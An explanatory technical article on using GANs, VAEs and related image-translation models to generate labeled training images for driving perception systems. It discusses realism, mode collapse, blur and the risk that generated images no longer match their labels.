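# GANs and VAEs as sources of training images for vehicle perception: realism and safety risks

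## What are GANs and VAEs, and why do driving systems need extra training images?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are two kinds of neural network that produce new images after training on existing ones. Engineers who work on driver assistance, self-driving cars and traffic cameras use them to make extra training images and to sharpen low-resolution images. Both uses support the perception system, the software that turns sensor data into a list of the objects, lanes and signs around a vehicle or on a monitored road. A perception system learns from example images, but examples of some of the most important road situations are hard to obtain.

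### The shortage

Cameras on cars record mostly ordinary traffic in ordinary light. As Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, common scenes recur many times in the recordings, while rare or dangerous ones are sparse. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for difficult situations, such as construction zones, sudden cut-ins, special vehicles, and animals or furniture on the road. An automatic search flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or about 2,000 miles, which is 0.03% of the total. The criteria are Waymo's own, and a looser definition would give a larger share, but difficult situations would probably still be rare.

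Statisticians call this shape a long tail: a few kinds of scene make up most of the data, and a great many others share the rest. Night driving also falls in the tail, because it is rare in the recordings even though it is common on real roads. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of unusual driving scenes, counts night as long-tail data because 88% of scenarios in its reference, the public driving dataset nuScenes, took place by day. To collect night images for *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020), researchers gathered dashboard videos from the internet, shot in cities from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, and picked out 4,297 usable frames by hand.

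*RoboTron-Sim* (2025) distinguishes scenes that are common but hard, usually because of weather or light, from scenes that combine rare conditions or odd behavior. A company can record fog and darkness by waiting for them, but it can't wait for a few thousand children to run into the road or stage the event with real children.

Somebody then has to label the images, which means recording the correct answer for each one, such as a box around each car together with the word "car". The time this takes depends heavily on the kind of label. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), annotators assigned a class to every pixel of 5,000 street images, which took more than an hour and a half per image on average, including quality control. Images of difficult driving conditions take longer. The 2,500 images in *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of such conditions, took 11,827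 hours to label, averaging from three hours for an easy image to 8 hours 40 minutes for a very hard one. Drawing boxes is much faster. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) assumes seven seconds per box and counts 17.9 objects in an average Cityscapes image, or about two minutes per image. So if a project needs only boxes, the main problem is the missing scenes, but if it needs pixel labels, the labeling may cost more than the driving. A generator that produced labeled images of rare scenes would help with both problems.

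### What a detector learns, and how mAP scores it

Most of this work tries to improve the detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and names their class. During training, the detector outputs boxes for an image, and a formula measures how far these are from the labels. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the mismatch and moves on to the next images. These labeled images are the detector's only source of information about what a pedestrian is, so it learns from a wrong label just as it does from a correct one.

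Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), on real images that the detector has not seen. Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, give the standard definitions. Each box comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. Its overlap with a labeled box is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labeled objects that it finds. Going down the list of boxes from the most confident to the least gives a curve of precision against recall. The area under that curve, after a smoothing step that removes its zigzags, is the average precision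 (AP) for the class. The mAP is the plain mean over all $C$ classes:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{AP}_i$$

Suppose the test images contain two cars, and "car" is the only class. The detector outputs box A (confidence 0.95, IoU 0.88 with the first car), box B (confidence 0.80, touching no car at all) and box C (confidence 0.60, IoU 0.62 with the second car). At a threshold of 0.5, box A gives precision 1 at recall one half. Box B is a false alarm. With box C the detector has found both cars using three boxes, so precision is two thirds at full recall. The area is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 83.3%. A stricter threshold turns box C into a second false alarm:

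| IoU threshold | Correct boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | A and C | 83.3% |
| 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | A | 50.0% |
| 0.90, 0.95 | none | 0% |
| Mean of all ten | | 50.0% |

The same three boxes score 83.3% by one convention and 50.0% by the other, and papers report both under the name mAP. The difference is also large for real detectors. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the largest model in *RF-DETR* (2025), a family of fast detectors, scores 78.5 at the 0.5 threshold and 60.1 averaged over the ten thresholds. The method of computing the area also changes the score a little. In an example with twelve cats, Padilla and colleagues get 88.64% or 89.58% from identical boxes, depending on how many points of the curve they include in the sum, and some claimed benefits of generated images are not much larger than this difference of 0.94 points.

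The score also weights every object in a class equally, so missing a pedestrian in front of the car affects it no more than missing one on the far sidewalk.

The oldest remedy for having too few images is data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered or generated examples. The simplest methods mirror or crop an existing image and adjust its bounding boxes to match, which takes very little computation. Even these methods rely on assumptions about the world. *RF-DETR* advises against using upside-down copies to train a person detector for a self-driving car, since they could lead it to mistake reflections in puddles for people. Mirroring also can't turn a day scene into a night scene, because that requires pixels that weren't in the original image.

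### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, its latent code, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training sets them against each other over a single quantity:

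$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images on the left and over random codes on the right. $V$ is high when the discriminator outputs values near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. The discriminator's training pushes $V$ up and the generator's training pushes it down. One round goes as follows:

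1. Draw a small batch of latent codes and run them through the generator, and draw an equally large batch of real images.
2. Compute $V$ on the two batches and adjust the discriminator's weights one small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Draw a fresh batch of codes and generate new images.
4. Pass these through the discriminator and adjust only the generator's weights, one small step in the direction that lowers $V$.

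In step 4, the generator never receives a real image. It learns only from the discriminator's signal about which changes to the generated pixels would raise the estimate of "real". Early in training this signal nearly vanishes, because $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat when the discriminator gives a crude image a score such as 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommend that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. At that score, the change raises the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw output from 0.01 to 0.99 and leaves the solution of the game the same.

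Why should this contest end in good images? For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ describe how often an image occurs among real and generated images. Take a crude case in which the discriminator can only tell night from day. If 12% of the real images show night and 4% of the generated ones do, the best output for a night image is 12/(12+4) = 0.75. Night images look "real" to the discriminator, so the generator's next steps produce more of them. If the generator overshoots to 20%, the value falls to 0.375 and the pressure reverses. It disappears only where the two frequencies agree and the discriminator outputs one half. Goodfellow and colleagues prove the general version: with the best discriminator in place, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence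 between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical.

This result is awkward for driving data because the ideal generator reproduces its training distribution, including any shortages. If 12% of the training images show night scenes, so will 12% of a perfect GAN's output. To get more, the user needs a way to request them, for example through a conditional GAN, in which both networks receive an extra input such as a class name. $V$ also doesn't train the generator to output a box or class name with each image.

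Real GANs fall short of the ideal. The proof assumes that training can change the distribution of generated images directly, but actual training changes a network's weights. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, states that the convergence results therefore do not apply in practice, and the textbook-style survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point.

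The best-known way a GAN falls short is mode collapse, in which the generator fails to produce some of the kinds of image in its training data. In the extreme case, many different codes produce the same picture. In the milder case, which is more worrying for road scenes, the pictures vary but some kinds of content are missing or too rare. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a program to assign each pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the totals. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. The researchers then took real photographs with people in them and searched for the closest images that the later layers of the generator could make. In those images, plausible background replaced large human figures. Better GANs omitted less. On bedroom images,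 the measured gap between real and generated object statistics fell from 428.4 for the weakest of three models to 22.6 for StyleGAN, the strongest, though StyleGAN still drew too few people. These models were not trained on street scenes, but people and cars are among the most important objects in images used to train driving systems.

Researchers disagree about why GANs leave out some kinds of image. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites theoretical work that found that a discriminator of realistic size cannot in general detect these omissions. When it can't, the generator isn't penalized for them. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) attributes the omissions to randomness in the training procedure. Removing that randomness almost eliminated them, but the GANs then overfitted and reproduced their training images, which are no use as extra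 data because the company already has them.

### How a VAE works, and why it blurs

Kingma and Welling (2013) had published the VAE half a year before the GAN, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It too has two networks, but they cooperate. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a latent code $z$ much shorter than the image, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The encoder's output is a small cloud of possible codes, with a center $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ for each number in the code, and training picks a random point from that cloud. For each training image the two networks maximize

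$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\text{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's cloud, $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given the code, and $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve around zero. The reconstruction term, on the left, rewards accurate rebuilding of the image. The KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes any difference between the cloud and the bell curve. For a single number in the code, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$. It is zero for a cloud with center $\mu = 0$ and width $\sigma = 1$, which carries no information about the image, and about 3.8 for a cloud with center 2 and width 0.1, which identifies the image quite precisely. The penalty keeps the clouds of different images close together, so after training a user can draw a code from the bell curve,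 feed it to the decoder and expect a sensible new image.

It also makes the clouds overlap, and blur comes in here. In the usual version the decoder outputs one image $\hat{x}(z)$ and treats the deviations of the real image from it as bell-shaped noise with a fixed width $s$. The reconstruction term then becomes

$$\log p(x|z) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2s^2}\,\|x - \hat{x}(z)\|^2$$

so maximizing it means minimizing the squared difference between the pixels. When several training images share a code, the output with the smallest squared error is their average, a result that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives in closed form. Imagine two street images with the same code. They differ only in the position of a thin pole, so that a certain pixel has brightness 0 in one and 200 in the other. A decoder that commits to 0 has squared errors of 0 and 40,000, on average 20,000. With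 100 it has 10,000 both times. Training therefore favors the gray value, and the output shows two faint poles where each original had one solid pole.

Blur affects small objects most. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) notes that most of the energy in natural images lies in coarse, slowly varying structure. The code is too short to hold everything, so the model learns to encode sky, road and walls. A distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels covers about 0.05% of a Cityscapes image, so blurring it barely changes the total error. One remedy described in the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) is PixelVAE, which produces sharper images by leaving the overall layout to the code and having the decoder predict each pixel from those it has already drawn.

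VAEs tend to leave out less of the training data than GANs do, though they blur much of it. A VAE's objective is a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data, which is a product over all training images. A value near zero for one image makes the whole product small, so the model has to assign some probability even to less common images, such as the occasional truck or night scene. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* describes the difference as precision against recall, where precision is the plausibility of individual images and recall is coverage of the data. GANs tend to produce plausible images, but they can generate a crisp, convincing street with nobody in it, or with details that match no real place.

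A missing pedestrian is much harder for someone checking the output to notice than a blurred one, because the omission leaves no trace in the image. Detecting it requires counting objects across thousands of images, as Bau and colleagues did.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. In training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a real image until nothing recognizable remains, and a network learns to predict the noise added at each stage. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, subtracting some of the predicted noise each time. Yan and Li (2023) give the mathematics in a survey of generative AI for road transport. Training again uses squared error, but each prediction determines only a small part of the picture and the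 next one builds on it, so the final image is not an average of all the possibilities. Diffusion models also have no discriminator to keep in balance. They are slower than GANs because each image takes many passes through the network instead of one. Many diffusion models still contain a VAE.

Road-scene research adopted generative models in roughly the same order as the rest of the field, but later. The VAE dates from 2013 and the GAN from 2014. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo surveyed GANs for automated driving in *Yes, we GAN* (2019) and found the area still little explored. The main use was image translation, which changes an image from one domain to another while keeping the scene. It could make simulator graphics look something like photographs, or change the light or weather. In 2024 Yan, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, listed GANs in *Forging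 Vision Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* as one of several answers to the shortage of driving data. The others included diffusion models, neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. The last two rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions so that a virtual camera can move through it.

In 2026, Reis and colleagues wrote that generated data for vehicles began with GANs, which were held back by mode collapse, and that diffusion models now dominate, mainly because users can steer them with text and other inputs. Their paper also compares real recordings, simulation and generative AI, using ratings based on the researchers' judgment rather than measurement. Generative AI rates well for cost, control and reproducibility, but poorly for accuracy and for coverage of rare events, the gap people most want it to fill. Real driving rates slightly better on rare events, at "limited". One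 reason the researchers give for generative AI's poor coverage is that generators depend on real recordings for training.

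## How does a generator make a labeled road scene?

A generated street image can train a detector only if its label is known. A plain GAN or VAE supplies no labels, so someone would have to label its images by hand. Researchers have therefore built generators that either draw an image to fit a given label or change only the appearance of an image that already has one. In both cases the engineer assumes that the finished image matches the label, but methods differ greatly in how far their training enforces this.

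### Drawing the image from a label map

A label map is a picture in which the color of each pixel stands for a class, such as road, car or person. Cityscapes annotators drew maps of this kind by hand. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, went in the opposite direction and turned the maps into photographs. Their method, pix2pix, is a conditional GAN in which the discriminator receives the label map $s$ together with the photograph $x$:

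$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}}(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{s,x}[\log D(s,x)] + \mathbb{E}_{s,z}[\log(1 - D(s,G(s,z)))]$$

The discriminator's score now depends on whether the image fits the map. A sharp picture of an empty street should get a low score if the map contains a pedestrian. Pix2pix also penalizes the average absolute difference between the generated image and the map's real photograph, with a weight of 100. This penalty helps the generator get the coarse layout right, while the discriminator, which scores small patches of the image, pushes it to produce realistic texture and sharp edges.

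To measure the fit, Isola and colleagues trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on real Cityscapes photographs. They then ran it on generated ones and counted the pixels where its answer matched the map:

| What the training rewards | Pixels that match the label map |
|---|---|
| Small absolute difference only | 42% |
| Discriminator that receives only the photograph | 22% |
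| Discriminator that receives photograph and map | 57% |
| Photograph, map and small absolute difference | 66% |
| (Real photographs, for comparison) | 80% |

The generator scored 22% when its discriminator never received the map, because it produced nearly the same image whatever map it was given. A training set made this way would pair nearly the same street image with thousands of different labels, almost all of them wrong. Real photographs scored 80% rather than 100% because the segmentation network makes mistakes.

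Pix2pix drew Cityscapes scenes at only 256 by 256 pixels, too coarse for distant objects. Its successor, pix2pixHD, reaches 2048 by 1024. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) built it from one network that draws the scene at half size and another that adds detail at full size. Three discriminators compare the result with real photographs at full, half and quarter size. The quarter-size discriminator covers most of the scene at once, which helps keep the layout consistent, and the full-size one helps refine the detail.

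For detectors, the more important change is the addition of a boundary map, which separates objects that touch. An ordinary label map shows a row of parked cars as a single blob of "car" color, with no indication of how many cars it contains. In the boundary map that Wang and colleagues add, a pixel has the value 1 if it belongs to a different object from any of its four neighbors. This gave adjacent cars sharper edges, and human raters preferred the car regions in 64% of comparisons. Without boundaries, a generator can match the label map pixel for pixel and still draw the wrong number of cars, which is a problem because a detector needs a separate box for each car.

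Wang and colleagues proposed using the method to make training data, because drawing a label map of a scene is much easier than obtaining a photograph of it. On their version of the segmentation test, 83.78% of pixels in the generated images matched the map, against 84.29% in real photographs. The gap was wider on mean IoU, at 0.64 against 0.69. Mean IoU applies the overlap measure used for boxes to the pixels of each class and averages over the classes, so a class with few pixels counts as much as road or sky. The wider gap suggests that the images fit their labels less well for small or rare classes, though we can't tell which ones from the two averages.

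Part of the trouble lay in a routine step inside the generator. Park, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, traced it to normalization, in which a layer subtracts the mean of its values and divides by their spread. Suppose a map consists only of sky and a layer turns it into a grid of 3s, while an all-grass map becomes a grid of 7s. Subtracting the mean leaves a grid of zeros in both cases, so the class is lost. Real maps contain more than one class, but their large uniform regions suffer from the same effect. The researchers' method, SPADE, normalizes only the values $h$ from the previous layer and then uses the label map to rescale and shift them at each position:

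$$\gamma_{y,x}(s)\,\frac{h_{y,x} - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_{y,x}(s)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread, and small networks compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the map. The map enters again at every layer, so the class information can't be lost. On Cityscapes, mean IoU rose from 58.3 with pix2pixHD to 62.3 with SPADE. *Efficient Semantic Image Synthesis via Class-Adaptive Normalization* (2020) later argued that SPADE helps mostly because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the class, and less because they vary with position.

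Park and colleagues compared SPADE with SIMS, an older method that stitches each scene together from pieces of real photographs. On Cityscapes, SIMS had the better Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, at 49.7 against 71.8 for SPADE. But its images matched their labels less closely, with a mean IoU of only 47.2, so choosing by FID alone would have favored the generator with the worse labels. When its collection contained no piece of the right shape, SIMS tended to use an object that didn't match the map.

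A single map can also yield several images. Pix2pix was poor at this because its generator learned to ignore the random numbers in its input. SPADE can take its random code from an encoder that compresses the style of a reference photograph. The encoder and generator then form a VAE, and the user can generate the same junction in the styles of different photographs, all with the same label.

All three generators learn from photographs paired with exact label maps, and Cityscapes offers only about 3,000 such pairs for training. The generators can produce more labeled images, but only after training on labels that are expensive to make.

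### Reusing the labels of a day photograph

Pairs are even harder to get for turning day into night. Isola and colleagues trained a day-to-night version of pix2pix on images from 91 webcams. This works because a fixed camera records the same view at both times. A traffic camera could also supply such pairs, although the cars in the view would differ. A camera on a moving car never records the same moment by day and by night.

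CycleGAN needs no pairs. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, train it on two separate piles of photographs, for example a pile $X$ of day scenes and a pile $Y$ of night scenes from other streets. One generator, $G$, turns day into night, and another, $F$, turns night into day. Each has its own discriminator and its own adversarial loss:

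$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_X(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log(1 - D_X(F(y)))]$$

These two losses are not enough. A generator that turned every day photograph into a convincing night photograph of some other street would satisfy them completely, since $D_Y$ only compares its output with night scenes in general. Zhu and colleagues point out that any reshuffling of inputs and outputs would do equally well. They therefore require that a photograph return to its original state after a trip through both generators. The cycle-consistency loss measures how far it fails to:

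$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and 10 times the cycle loss.

Consider a day photograph of 640 by 480 pixels with two labels, a box around a parked car and a box of 20 by 50 pixels around a pedestrian. Suppose it is also one of the training images. It then goes through the following steps:

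1. $G$ turns the photograph $x$ into a night version $G(x)$, with a dark sky and perhaps some lamplight on the road.
2. $D_Y$ scores overlapping patches of $G(x)$, each 70 by 70 pixels, on how closely they resemble patches of real night photographs.
3. $F$ turns $G(x)$ back into a day image, and the program adds up the pixel differences between this image and $x$.
4. The program adjusts the weights of all four networks a little. Real night photographs go round the same loop in the opposite direction.
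5. Once training is over, the engineer keeps only $G$, runs the labeled photograph through it, and copies both boxes unchanged to the night image.

Step 5 assumes that the labels still fit the image after translation. The pedestrian must still be visible inside the same 20 by 50 pixels, the car must still be a car, and no new object may have appeared without a box. The formulas don't include boxes or classes, so training never checks any of this directly.

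The cycle loss gives the assumption some indirect support, because $F$ can redraw the pedestrian in the right place only if $G(x)$ contains some trace of one. But, as in a VAE, small objects barely affect the loss. If the pedestrian vanished and $F$ filled the gap with background that differed from the original by 60 brightness levels out of 255, the average difference over the whole image would rise by only about 0.2 levels. The trace also doesn't have to look like a pedestrian to a detector, which is one way generated images can contradict their labels.

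### Translation through a shared latent code

Another way to tie the night image to the day image is to encode both as the same description of the scene. *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017) presents a method called UNIT, which assumes that a day photograph and a night photograph of the same scene have the same latent code $z$. In the paper's example, the code would hold something like "car in front, trees in back", and each domain's decoder would fill in the appropriate colors.

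UNIT combines a VAE and a GAN for each domain, for a total of six networks: two encoders, two decoders that double as generators, and two discriminators. To translate a day image, the program encodes it with the day encoder and decodes the result with the night decoder. The encoders share the weights of their last layer and the decoders share those of their first layer, where the networks handle the scene as a whole instead of individual pixels. Liu and colleagues concede that sharing weights doesn't by itself ensure that matching scenes get the same code, so adversarial training has to align the codes.

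The VAE part adds a training task with a known right answer. Nobody has the true night version of a given day photograph, but the day encoder and decoder must also rebuild the day photograph itself, which the program can check pixel by pixel. A code that left out the parked car would make the rebuilt image worse. UNIT fixes the width of each code's cloud at 1, so the KL penalty for each number in the code reduces to $\tfrac12\mu^2$, which pulls the codes of both domains toward the same region around zero. The night decoder was trained on codes from night photographs, and as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, that training would not help if the codes it received during translation had a very different distribution.

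UNIT also includes a cycle-consistency loss. To measure what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues translated satellite images into street maps, a task with known correct outputs, and counted a pixel as correct if its color came within 16 levels of the true one. Accuracy was 56.9% with the cycle loss but without the shared weights and the rebuilding task (which amounts to CycleGAN), 56.8% with the shared weights but no cycle loss, and 60.0% with everything. The shared weights and the cycle loss therefore work about equally well alone, and combining them helps a little. It is uncertain whether this holds for street scenes, because flat map colors are a much easier target.

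The researchers showed example pictures of translated street scenes. They trained on frames from driving videos, including 86,165 sunny or daytime frames and 36,280 night frames, and found the results realistic. Translating night into day was harder than the reverse because it required adding detail that the dark image lacked. Uřičář and colleagues at Valeo, however, noted that careful inspection reveals artifacts in images from pix2pix, CycleGAN and UNIT.

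A UNIT model gives essentially one night version of each day image, although a real street can be dry or wet, well lit or almost black. Huang and colleagues addressed this with MUNIT, which splits the code in two. The content code $c$ describes the spatial structure of the scene, and both domains share it. The style code $s$ describes how that structure looks in one particular domain. To make a night image, the program takes the content code $c_1$ of a day photograph, draws a random night style $s_2$ from a bell curve and decodes the two together:

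$$x_{1\to2} = G_2(c_1, s_2)$$

Given ten random styles, MUNIT produces ten night images of one scene, all with the original's labels. MUNIT is not strictly a VAE, because its encoders output a single code instead of a distribution and its objective has no KL term. It trains by reconstructing images from their codes and codes from their images. Huang and colleagues prove that enforcing ordinary cycle consistency would reduce the model to one output per input, so they require it to recover the original image only when the reverse translation uses the original style.

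MUNIT makes the assumption about labels unusually explicit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the content code as holding information such as the image's label. If that is true, changing the style can't affect the label. But training determines what each code stores, and no loss term compares the content code with an actual label. Huang and colleagues also assume that both domains have the same distribution of content. Road recordings can easily violate this assumption, for instance if the day images come from busy city centers and the night images from quiet suburbs.

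### Starting from a simulator

A driving simulator places every car and pedestrian in the scene, so it can label them exactly without extra work. But simulated images look different from real ones. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) report in *CyCADA* that a segmentation network labeled 93% of pixels in real street images correctly after training on real images, but only 54% after training on simulated ones. This drop results from the domain gap, the difference between the images a model learned from and those it processes in use.

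CyCADA narrows the gap by translating the simulator's images into the style of real photographs, with the same adversarial and cycle losses as CycleGAN, and then training the perception model on the result. If $X_S$ and $Y_S$ are the simulated images and their labels, and $f_T$ is the model for real streets, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_T,\ G_{S\to T}(X_S),\ Y_S\big)$$

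The generator has processed the images in this expression but not the labels. With the full method, which also aligns the model's internal features across the two domains, accuracy on real streets rose from 54% to 82%.

Hoffman and colleagues did not trust the cycle loss to preserve the labels. In one trial, they translated photographs of house numbers into the style of handwritten digits. Some outputs satisfied both losses, because they looked like handwriting and turned back into the original photographs correctly, but they no longer showed the right digit, so their labels were wrong.

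Their remedy, the semantic-consistency loss, uses a classifier trained on the labeled source images. The researchers freeze the classifier, apply it to each image before and after translation, and penalize the generator when the two predictions differ. Of the methods for unpaired images described here, only this one has a loss term that refers to classes. The safeguard is imperfect because the classifier makes mistakes, particularly on images in a style it wasn't trained on. When the researchers kept this loss but removed the cycle loss, some digits still changed into others.

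A simulator can also supply only the label map, with a GAN generating all the pixels. Cao and Ramezani (2022), in *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles*, propose this for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's segmentation camera outputs an image in which each type of object has its own color, and a conditional GAN trained on Cityscapes would turn these images into photorealistic ones. This is appealing because CARLA can stage scenes too dangerous to film, including accidents reconstructed from police reports. Cao and Ramezani tested detectors on bad weather and on video of the fatal 2018 Uber crash, but those tests compare real data with real plus simulated data, so they don't show what the GAN step adds.

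A label map records object classes but not rain or darkness. If a user sets CARLA to a stormy night and passes only the map to the GAN, the GAN will draw the scene in the weather and light of its Cityscapes training photographs, and the rare condition will be lost. Translating the rendered image instead, as CyCADA does, at least gives the generator the darkness as input.

Simulator labels also depend on rules that people choose. Cao and Ramezani's tool labels an object only if it is within 120 meters, it is more than 25 pixels tall, and more than two corners of its surrounding box are visible. A pedestrian 24 pixels tall would appear in the picture without a label, and a detector would normally learn to treat that pedestrian as background. The cutoff is a reasonable way to exclude objects that are too hard to detect, but it leaves the "exact" labels incomplete.

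Translation from simulation also handles people worst, at least in UNIT's results. When Liu and colleagues translated images from the simulated dataset SYNTHIA into the style of Cityscapes, buildings, sky, roads and cars came out better than people did.

### Adding or changing a single object

Often a project has enough street scenes and lacks only one kind of object. Uřičář and colleagues mention context-aware object placement, which adds objects where they would plausibly occur, as a way to enlarge datasets with few pedestrians. More directly, a pix2pixHD user can paste the outline of a person onto the road in the label map, mark its boundary and generate the image again. The user chose the position and class, so both are known, but the user has to assume that the generator drew a recognizable person inside the outline. Generators do this least reliably for small or unusual shapes. The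 same tool can replace trees with buildings or change the color of one car without changing the other objects' bounding boxes.

A map that contains only the class "traffic sign" specifies where a sign stands but not what is printed on it, so a generator can't use the map to produce labeled examples of a particular speed limit. A conditional GAN can take the sign's name as input, and that name then serves as the image's label. Even a plain VAE could generate images of a scarce sign if an engineer trained it only on pictures of that sign, since every output would have the same label. However, there are few pictures of a scarce sign to train on, and a VAE would blur the thin strokes that distinguish a 30 from an 80.

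In images from road cameras, the label may be the vehicle's identity. Vehicle re-identification means finding the same car again in another camera's images, and the main obstacle is the change in viewing angle. According to *Trends in Vehicle Re-identification Past, Present, and Future* (Zakria, Deng and colleagues, 2021), the front, rear and side of a car have no visual patterns in common. Two different cars photographed from the same side can therefore look more alike than two views of one car.

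Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *VehicleGAN*, redraw each vehicle from a standard angle so that a matching program can compare like with like. One network finds 20 key points on a vehicle, such as wheels, lights and license plate, and these define its pose. The generator receives a photograph $I_o$ and a target pose $P_t$ and draws the vehicle in that pose. It then receives its own output together with the original pose $P_o$ and must recover the photograph:

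$$I_o^t = G(I_o, P_t), \qquad I_o^o = G(I_o^t, P_o), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|I_o^o - I_o\|_1$$

This is the cycle idea again, with one generator converting the image in both directions. If the training data include a second photograph of the same vehicle in the target pose, the program also compares the output with it. If not, it uses a photograph of another vehicle of the same type and limits part of the comparison to the area enclosed by the key points, so that the background doesn't interfere.

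Further losses are meant to preserve the vehicle's identity by comparing colors, textures and shapes as encoded by an image-recognition network. None of them checks the characters on the license plate. A photograph of a car's front also contains no information about a dent or sticker at the back, so the generator has to fill in whatever the camera could not record. VehicleGAN therefore relies on the generated side still belonging to the same car. This is a stronger assumption than CycleGAN's, because every object labeled in a CycleGAN image is at least visible in the source image.

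Li and colleagues found that simply adding the redrawn vehicles to the training set was "not satisfactory", because real and redrawn images produced different features. They instead trained one network on real photographs and another on redrawn ones. Each network describes a vehicle with 2,048 numbers, and the system joins the two descriptions into one of 4,096. It needs both descriptions in use as well as in training, so half of the numbers it uses to compare vehicles come from redrawn images.

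## Do generated images make detectors better?

Generated images usually improve a detector that has few or no real examples of the conditions it will work in. The benefit shrinks as the number of real examples grows, and some published gains come partly from longer training or would also have come from much simpler image edits. Researchers measure the benefit with downstream tests, in which they train one detector with generated images and another without them, then score both on real images.

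### Starting with no real examples

In *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021) tested whether generated night images could improve a detector trained only on day images. Working at a Volkswagen research center in California, they recorded about eight hours of highway driving. They trained a YOLO detector on 3,511 labeled day images of cars, motorbikes and big vehicles. On 148 real night images, its mAP was 20.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then converted the day images to night with a CycleGAN, kept the original bounding boxes and added the 3,511 converted images to the training set. The night mAP rose to 44.5, while the score on day images barely changed.

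Real night photographs were probably slightly better for training than the same number of generated ones. Adding 150 real night images to the day images gave a night mAP of 37.9, and adding 150 generated ones gave 34.3. The researchers trained each detector five times, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.8, so the overall difference could be chance. The difference is clearer for cars alone, at 38.2 against 34.4 with standard deviations of about 1. Generated images make up for this in quantity, because the generator can convert every day image, while the researchers had only about 150 labeled night photographs for training after setting aside the test images.

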